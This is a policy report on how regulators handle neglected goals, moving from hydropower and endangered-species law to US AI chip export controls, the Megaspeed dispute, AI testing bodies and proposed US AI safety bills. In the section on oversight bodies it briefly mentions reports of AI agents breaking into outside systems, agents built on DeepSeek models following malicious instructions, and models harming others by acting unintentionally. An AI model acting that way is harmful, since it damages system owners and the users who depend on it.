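Another agency can argue for a neglected goal, and the law can affect how easily its advice is ignored. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, distinguish several levels of consultation. At the weakest, an agency asks for advice only if it wants to. Stronger laws require it to ask for advice, respond publicly, or follow the advice unless it can justify doing otherwise. At the strongest level, it cannot act until the other agency agrees.

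Congress used one of the stronger remedies for hydropower. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses nonfederal dams, had long concentrated on electricity. The Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986 strengthened the role of fish and wildlife agencies. The commission must accept their recommendations unless it finds that these conflict with the law, and it must publish its reasons for rejecting any. Handler explains in *Savior, Villain, or Victim* that the commission must also give a dam's environmental effects the same weight as its economic benefits.

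*Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2005) uses this case to argue that Congress can make an agency pay attention to a secondary goal by empowering other agencies to lobby it. Fish and wildlife agencies have biologists, data and a reason to keep pressing. According to Biber's *The More the Merrier*, their involvement made the commission consider the harm dams do to fish more than it had before.

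Statistical evidence supports this argument. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) analyzes how the commission responded to 933 recommendations for 72 hydropower projects that it relicensed between 1980 and 1996. The 1986 law substantially changed the commission's decisions, while the Clinton administration's arrival had a mixed effect. The agencies made about 13 recommendations per project, so a rise in the acceptance rate from 50 to 70 percent, for example, would have added two or three conditions to a typical licence.

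The study compares decisions over time, so growing public concern about rivers could explain part of the change. The number of accepted recommendations also does not show how much fish benefited, since the commission might accept the cheap ones and reject those that would greatly reduce a dam's output. Relicensing is also slow. Owners must start at least five years before their licence expires, partly to leave time for studies and consultation.

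### A veto for another agency

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 goes further than the hydropower law. A federal agency whose project may affect a protected species must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service (Marten Law's *Ninth Circuit Broadens Access to ESA Decision Making Drafts*).

Most consultations are informal and end when both sides agree that the project is unlikely to cause harm. Otherwise, the wildlife agency writes an opinion on whether the project would jeopardize the species' survival. If it would, the wildlife agency suggests alternatives. The agency in charge of the project can't lawfully go ahead with the original plan unless it gets an exemption, which is why Biber describes the Fish and Wildlife Service as having an effective veto.

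The veto can stop large projects. In 1978 the Supreme Court blocked the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter. Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions, and in 1979 passed a law that let the dam go ahead. In the dispute over the northern spotted owl, the Bureau of Land Management asked the committee to exempt 44 timber sales in Oregon, and the committee exempted 13 of them in 1992.

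Such cases are rare. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015, and found that no project was stopped or extensively changed because of a jeopardy finding. The median informal consultation took 13 days and the median formal one 62, so delays were usually modest.

These figures could mean that the veto has little effect, or that it works so well that agencies change harmful plans before they receive a formal opinion. The law's influence on the owl dispute makes the second explanation believable, but the Fish and Wildlife Service may also have become reluctant to issue findings that would cause a political fight. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to compare agencies' first plans with what they built.

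A veto also changes who benefits from capturing an agency. Biber points out that a group trying to stop an activity needs to capture only the agency with the veto, while a company that wants approval has to satisfy both agencies. The veto makes a lenient regulator less dangerous, but the agency that holds it may block too much because it gets no credit for useful projects. Biber also warns that agencies with separate goals can interfere with each other's work when those goals affect one another.

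### Measuring and publishing the neglected goal

An overseer can reward work on a neglected goal only if it can see the results. A 1996 law required US water suppliers to report every year on contaminants in their water, and the larger ones had to mail the report to their customers. This difference in requirements makes the law a good test of publication as a remedy.

The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the requirement to mail reports to customers reduced serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Suppliers test their own water, so changes in testing might explain some of the fall. But the size of the effect suggests that customers who normally notice only price can also press suppliers on safety.

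Some safety statistics are easy to improve without making anyone safer. The Department of the Interior reports about 11,980 inspections of offshore oil and gas structures in 2025. An inspector with 100 working days could do 100 one-day inspections or 20 thorough five-day ones, and a target based on the number of inspections would favour the short ones. People can also change which cases are counted. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, economists found that hospitals and surgeons had become less willing to operate on the sickest patients.

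People have a harder time gaming a measure of their performance when someone else collects the data and they can't predict what that person will check. A few dozen random checks can be enough. If a company leaves a tenth of its accidents out of its reports, an auditor who picks 50 accidents at random from hospital and repair records has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that the company omitted.

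The measure should also be based on events that are closely related to the harm but much more common. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 40 years and 100 near misses a year. If a reform halves both risks, near misses should fall to about 50 in the first year, a much larger drop than chance would normally cause. It might take a century to detect the improvement by counting disasters.

Companies can hide near misses, so the offshore safety bureau pays for SafeOCS, a neutral organization that collects companies' reports of incidents and equipment failures. Companies responsible for more than 90 percent of production take part in its voluntary programme. Even so, it took more than a decade to begin publishing consistent figures, partly because companies feared legal liability, according to the National Academies. A regulator that punishes companies for the near misses they report will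 soon receive fewer reports. It can avoid this by using the reports to learn about risks and basing penalties on its own inspections.

Unannounced exercises are harder to manipulate because companies can't prepare for them, but even a good measure does little for a neglected goal if nobody has to act on poor results. The safety bureau uses these exercises to test companies' readiness for oil spills, but it met its target for the most valuable ones in only one of seven years, according to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*. Its officials' reasons included other priorities and a shortage of staff. The bureau's rules for spill response plans date from 1997, and as of May 2026 an update was stalled within the Interior Department.

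### Choosing a remedy

Carrigan and Poole conclude that every way of organizing a regulator has drawbacks, and that managers can reduce them if they know where to expect trouble. Biber thinks the right arrangement depends on how the goals interact, the agencies' cultures and political pressure. A legislature therefore needs to know why an agency neglects a goal before it chooses a remedy. Publishing accident data won't help inspectors whose managers overrule them, and a separate safety body will still fail if it has too few inspectors.

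| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost or risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Leaders trade safety for another goal | Duplicated work, poor coordination and a long rebuilding period | Limited: detailed audits of the offshore split, but money and rules changed at the same time |
| Ranking goals in law | Staff and courts can't tell which goal gives way | Neglect of the lower goals | Mixed: effective for soot limits, which courts enforced, but weak for wildlife refuges |
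| Protected internal unit | Managers overrule or ignore specialists | Isolation from colleagues, and easy reversal if the law doesn't protect the unit | Weak: a few cases without good comparisons |
| Comments from other agencies | An agency lacks information about a goal or a reason to consider it | Slower decisions, and advice that the agency may reject | Moderate: 933 hydropower recommendations compared over time |
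| Binding review by another agency | An agency hears objections but proceeds anyway | Delay and excessive caution | Moderate on how rarely reviewers block projects, weak on how often agencies change their plans |
| Required measurement and publication | Overseers and the public don't notice neglect | Gaming, and the expense of collecting good data | Fairly strong for drinking water, weak for rare disasters |

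## What happened when AI chip export controls began to raise revenue?

The US Commerce Department already combines several of the goals that lawmakers might give an AI oversight body. It promotes American business and decides which AI chips companies may sell to China. Since January 2026, the sales it allows there have also raised money through a 25 percent tariff. That money goes to the Treasury, not the department.

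### How the department licenses chip exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports that could help foreign armed forces. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, answers to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress called for limits on exports that would add significantly to another country's military power, but only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy. Congress did not say how much economic harm would justify a weaker limit.

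A company that wants to export a controlled chip tells the bureau what the chip can do, who is buying it and what the buyer will use it for. The bureau usually consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. If they disagree, a committee led by Commerce decides, and a department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. Under a "presumption of denial", the bureau expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", it considers each sale without that presumption.

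The bureau also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that cannot buy US technology without a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides which companies to add. A majority vote is enough to add a company. But Commerce chairs the committee and writes the rule that puts the committee's decisions into effect, which gives it a chance to delay a listing that the other departments want.

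### From a ban to a 25 percent share

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since late 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

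The administration's demand for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China became public in August 2025. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, later told lawmakers he had informed the administration that the company would not pay because he saw no legal basis for it (News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026)).

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. He excluded Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the administration had once proposed 50 percent and that he had suggested 15 before accepting 25, as BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports.

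The bureau turned the announcement into a rule five weeks later. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* sets out what an applicant must show, including that:

- exports to China will not delay US customers' orders or use factory capacity needed for their chips;
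- the chips' total computing power will not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States;
- an independent US laboratory will test every shipment;
- the buyer screens its own customers, so that foreign armed forces cannot use the chips remotely.

The first condition mainly protects American companies' access to chips. The bureau therefore uses the same licence to serve both industry and security. Kessler also combined the two in his public explanation, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

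### Why the government used a tariff

The government could not simply charge Nvidia for its licences. The 2018 act bans fees for submitting, processing or considering an export licence application, and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo. A 25 percent share of chip sales would face the same objection.

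Trump instead taxed the chips as they entered the country. On January 14, 2026, he imposed a 25 percent tariff under a 1962 law that lets presidents restrict imports for national security. Most Nvidia chips are made abroad. A company imports them into the United States, pays the tariff, has them tested and then exports them to China. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the government allows no "drawback", the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

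The tariff covers two narrow ranges of chip performance, one around the H200 and the other around a rival chip from AMD. It exempts chips for US data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the tariff essentially carries out Trump's promise of a 25 percent payment, although it isn't specific to China.

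ArentFox Schiff suggests that the tariff may let the government collect its share without breaking the ban on licence fees. Nvidia pays nothing for its application, and it would owe the same tariff on chips it imported and then sold to an allied country. But the bureau kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from outside the United States, so a company that wants the easier review must bring its chips through the United States and pay the tariff. Testing the chips in a US laboratory is a security reason for requiring that route, but it doesn't explain why the government taxes them on arrival.

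*Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on Congress's tax-writing committees call the arrangement "an unconstitutional export tax system". Chip companies could challenge it in court but have little reason to, because winning might cost them their access to China. Huang described it in testimony as a regulation, not a revenue share or an agreement.

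### How much the government has collected

Sales started slowly, partly because China's government also restricted them. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August China began letting H200s in under its own case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China that month (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

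Taylor, a former Trump administration official who now criticizes the president, found $2.4 billion of licensed sales in Nvidia's accounts for the quarter that ended in October, about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported. The department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies. That $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, about 14 percent of the number licensed.

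Taylor also found customs statistics showing $955 million in tariffs assessed on this class of chips through early November. He attributes between $600 million and $820 million of that to Nvidia's disclosed sales. The rest could come from other companies or from chips bound for other countries. Taylor found no published account of how much the government had collected or what had happened to the money.

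Little of this money could have reached the bureau, because its budget does not depend on the tariffs. It could not pay for more inspectors by approving more sales. According to Mayer Brown, Congress was about to give the bureau at least $10 million to enforce the limits on advanced AI chips in fiscal 2026. The tariffs assessed were about 95 times that amount.

### The dispute over Megaspeed

In November 2026 the department was criticised for how it had handled Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore. Megaspeed had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips, and US officials suspected it might be diverting some to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

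*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), published by Axios on November 11, reported that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion three times that year. Its six unnamed high-level sources had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. Some accused Lutnick of stalling, and one said that Lutnick and Kessler had refused to act when other officials pressed them. The table combines the three approvals the sources described with the steps officials have confirmed.

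| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The bureau opens an investigation of Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials inspect a Megaspeed site, and Nvidia puts the company on its internal "no-sell" list |
| May 2026 | Trump approves action, according to Axios's sources |
| August 2026 | Trump approves action again, according to the same sources |
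| November 5, 2026 | Trump approves action a third time, according to the same sources |
| November 23, 2026 | The department files a rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List |

A department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, denied Axios's report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick at the White House on November 5, but did not immediately comment on the other allegations. *Trump Officials Clashed Over Firm at Heart of Nvidia Affair* (Swanson and Mickle, 2026) also described a confrontation, citing people briefed on it. In that account, Lutnick replied that the department could now move quickly.

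Bessent then criticized the Commerce Department on the record, telling CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in Catalini and Rugaber's *Nvidia scandal sparks Trump cabinet split*. His statement is stronger evidence of a delay than the anonymous accounts, although he was also defending his own department's record.

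Congress has since questioned both the company and the department. Teter testified that he had contacted the bureau's investigators in August 2025 to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information. He said he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing. An unnamed department official told Newsweek that Kessler had instructed the investigators to handle the case "strictly by the book" (Mollman 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*).

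Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, withdrew, and agreed again after the committee's Republican chairman threatened to compel him (*US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)). The hearing is now set for December 17. The White House says Trump has complete confidence in him.

Some legislators want a larger role for Congress. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has proposed that the department notify Congress 30 days before licensing advanced AI chips for China. He and another Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, have called for export control legislation before the end of the year, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

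### Why the government allowed H200 sales

Trump made the 25 percent payment a condition of H200 sales, so revenue mattered. If Nvidia sold all 580,000 licensed chips at $30,000 each, the payment, collected as a tariff, would raise about $4.4 billion. But a government that mainly wanted money would probably have allowed sales of Nvidia's newest chips too, and not capped exports at half of US shipments. The administration had also agreed to resume H20 sales before its demand for 15 percent became public, though officials may have discussed payment privately by then.

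The bureau took part in the decision because the president wanted the policy. Trump announced it, and the bureau presented its rule as following from his announcement. Nvidia had lobbied hard for the change. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling less powerful chips would discourage China from developing its own and keep it dependent on the United States. This argument fits the decision to allow sales of the H200 but not of newer chips.

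China's response casts doubt on whether the strategy will work. James reports that the Chinese government restricted H200 imports while Chinese chipmakers took over much of the market. But officials could have sincerely believed in the strategy even if it fails.

Trade talks may also have helped. Trump had agreed a trade truce with President Xi Jinping less than six weeks before he announced the H200 decision, and ArentFox Schiff expected the bureau to grant licences as long as US-China relations stayed good. The evidence best supports the view that the president made the decision, that Nvidia's lobbying helped bring it about, and that the dependence argument was its main justification. Revenue was one of the terms of the sale, but probably not the main reason for it.

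### Why the department was slow to list Megaspeed

Revenue is an even weaker explanation for the delay over Megaspeed. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company about seven months before the tariff began, and chips shipped directly from Asian factories to data centres in Southeast Asia would not incur the tariff anyway. If Chinese customers had instead bought $4 billion worth of H200s under licence, the government would have collected about $1 billion. A department that wanted more revenue therefore had a reason to stop diversion, unless it feared that China would retaliate by blocking licensed sales.

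Lobbying could have played a part, but there is little evidence that it did. Nvidia's lawyer contacted the investigators, but a person familiar with their work told Catalini and Rugaber that the company had not intervened. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it would have lost few direct sales from a listing. It might still have worried about wider restrictions on data centres in Southeast Asia.

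The Commerce Department may also have wanted firmer evidence. The bureau had passed the investigation to the Justice Department, and even the final rule cites only a "significant risk" of diversion, not actual diversion. But a risk is enough for a listing. Stephen Wilcox, a former bureau official, told Newsweek that Commerce should have listed Megaspeed when the investigation began.

Concern about relations with China has the most direct support. Lutnick warned Trump that the controls would "start a trade war with China", according to Axios's sources. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Cabinet Disputes Span Air Travel, Iran War and China Policy* (2026) reports that Trump later said Lutnick and Bessent held "different views" on China. Yet Bessent and the US trade representative, who handled much of the negotiation with China, wanted the listing. The delay therefore looks more like Lutnick's own judgement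 than a requirement of the trade talks. This conclusion is tentative because it rests largely on anonymous accounts from one side.

Trump's role is also unclear. If he approved action in May, he could have insisted on it then. One official told Axios that Lutnick had previously met him privately to change his mind. The department acted only after the dispute became public, less than two weeks after the Axios report, which suggests that publicity had made it harder for its leaders to keep delaying.

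## Which goals have AI oversight bodies been given, and which have prevailed?

The US Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports, also contains the government's centre for testing advanced AI models. Other governments have also put AI oversight close to officials who promote the industry. Few of these oversight bodies can stop a company from releasing a model, and all are new, so they have made far fewer decisions than the older agencies. But their overseers have already changed the purpose of several of them.

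### The US testing centre

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was to develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI models and guidelines for reducing the risks. It had no power over companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before release.

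In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute's guidelines had always been voluntary. The centre kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also gained two duties that served competitiveness: assessing foreign rivals' AI and guarding US companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

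The centre's work partly followed this new mission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on US models to follow malicious instructions. But it also kept testing American models. In May 2026 it signed agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026).

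The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST has also made it the title of its main web page on AI. That page, *Super intelligence*, describes the agency's work in one sentence that lists research, testing, standards and best practices but not safety. Descriptions like this are weak evidence of what staff do, and the centre's funding and leadership are more informative.

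#### Money and leadership

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked for the centre to get more money.

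A staff shortage would matter more if Congress made testing compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require each model to be tested by the centre before release, but would let the developer go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. If, for example, developers released 40 models a year and the centre could finish only 25 tests on time, 15 models would reach the public without a completed test. A developer could improve its chances of avoiding one by releasing when the centre was busy.

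In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as well. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

#### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), in which Reuters summarizes a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the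 centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI.

In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think access to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

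Both predictions could come true. A tester whose warning reaches the president directly has a better chance of stopping a dangerous release than one who must first persuade the Commerce Department. But direct reporting also makes it easier for the White House to keep the warning from everyone else. Publication would reduce that risk, so the halt in publishing is more worrying than the change in reporting lines. The centre also has little legal protection, since no statute establishes it and officials can reorganize it without asking Congress.

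### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration's policy on AI safety has changed quickly. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and new reports emerged of AI agents breaking into outside systems, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". On September 29, however, he signed an accord on model safety with the leaders of the largest AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" at the same time.

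The accord is voluntary. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check that they kept their promises. A company that breaks a promise may damage its reputation, but its rivals and the public have no obvious way under the accord to enforce that promise.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Trump also made Clayton his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. The White House has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks, but its statement about the force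 also promised "continued U.S. leadership". Clayton therefore coordinates work on both safety and competitiveness, and the White House has not said which comes first.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has since asked developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. It also describes a proposed licensing law as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies already treat the administration's approval as more than optional. LawAI, a legal research group, objects to the government acting against AI companies under powers that were not designed for AI and that offer the companies no due process. Under an informal system, the government can stop a dangerous model quickly, but it can also treat a president's friends and critics differently.

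### Oversight bodies elsewhere

The European Union's AI Office has the widest mix of goals and some of the strongest powers. The European Commission created it in 2024 to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The office also helps start-ups, supports research and encourages companies and governments to use AI. It can demand information from a developer, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to fine began only in August 2026, so nobody knows yet how it will use that power when a strict decision would hurt a European company.

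According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, and that simpler rules would help European business compete. The late standards would justify a delay even for a legislature that cared only about safety. The same amendment also tightened the Act by banning apps that make fake nude images.

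Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as the US centre and also lacks the power to block a model. It sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet the institute has kept a budget of about £66 million a year and continued to publish research, including a long report on AI trends in December 2025.

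The contrast with the United States suggests that neither renaming a testing body nor placing it in a shared department is enough to leave it short of resources. But Britain also has less to lose from strict testing, because American companies own most of the leading models it examines.

South Korea and Japan have put promotion first more openly. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, makes its science ministry responsible for developing the AI industry and for building public trust in it. The ministry can order a company to stop breaking the rules, but the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 law has no fines. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. Under its AI strategy, the government aims to make Japan the easiest country in which to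 develop and use AI.

New York has the closest thing to a specialized AI safety regulator of any US state. Its RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which will charge large developers for the cost of overseeing them. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that legislators first passed would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban.

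New York's final law therefore resembles those of California and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The new office's parent department is legally required to promote the growth of New York's financial industry, but not its AI industry. This creates less of a conflict than the one in Washington, although banks and investors with money in AI could still complain about strict oversight.

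| Body | Goals | Power over a model's release | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISSI | Testing, standards and US competitiveness | None of its own | $10 million a year from Congress |
| EU AI Office | Enforcement, innovation and wider use of AI | Can restrict or recall general-purpose models | Mostly the EU budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing on serious risks | None | About £66 million a year from the government |
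| South Korea's science ministry | Industry growth and public trust | Can order violations to stop | National budget |
| Japan's AI headquarters | Development and use of AI, with attention to risk | None; gives guidance | National budget |
| New York's AI office | Transparency about safety | None | Charges on large developers |

### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

Congress has yet to pass a law on the safety of advanced AI. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts that month to speed two safety bills through the Senate. In November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They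 will still need some Republican votes, since most Senate bills need 60 votes and Trump can veto what passes.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford identify three serious proposals. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States the global leader in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

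Under the July text, the largest developers would have to hire a private "independent verification organization" licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model, even if the company was using it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

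The verifiers' July test counted a model as acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and carry a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. Under a fixed limit on risk of, say, one in 1,000, it would fail whatever its benefits. The test therefore lets economic gains offset danger in the safety assessment, and developers would know more about the supposed benefits than anyone checking them.

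The bill also made the secretary's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from conflicting or improvised orders, which were LawAI's main worry. But if a secretary hesitated, as Lutnick allegedly did over Megaspeed, the Defense Department could not act instead. A company could challenge an order in court, and Congress would receive a copy of it. The summary mentions no duty for the secretary to explain a decision not to issue an order.

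The new regulator would also have started with very little. The blog post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text established the under secretary in a single line of its definitions, with no budget and no special power to hire experts. An earlier draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year. The commerce secretary could choose the under secretary without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need. The under secretary would then have had 180 days to write the main rules.

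According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed too dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models harmed others by acting in ways the developers had not intended.

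The bill goes furthest in letting safety override speed. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities, or how much computing power and other resources went into them. It could also require a minimum amount of human oversight. Hashim thinks this power would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

The sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs wants "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models, while Maloy emphasizes clear rules and outside checks (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). They do not say in their announcement who would pay the evaluators. If the money came from the centre's present budget, it would pay for little evaluation. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other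 measures would wait 18 months, which Hashim considers the bill's biggest problem.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verification organizations would do the checking. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had earlier praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

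When officials do nothing, a model that needs a licence has to wait, while one subject only to an emergency power can go ahead. For decades the FDA has required drugs to wait for approval, and patients eventually campaigned against the delays. AI companies would be at least as well organized as those patients, so the regulator could expect pressure to approve models quickly.

#### Who would have the last word

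All three bills would put the regulator under the commerce secretary, whose job includes helping American companies grow. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would give the secretary personally the power to stop a model. The SAFE AI Act's binding standards would make a lenient decision harder to excuse, so it would protect safety better than the FRONTIER Act if the secretary cared mostly about growth. That protection would be incomplete, because the secretary's department would also write the standards.

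Other proposals may compete with these three. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework with a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Anthropic's own draft bill, which it had circulated to lawmakers, leaked the same month. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

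### A regulator paid for by the industry

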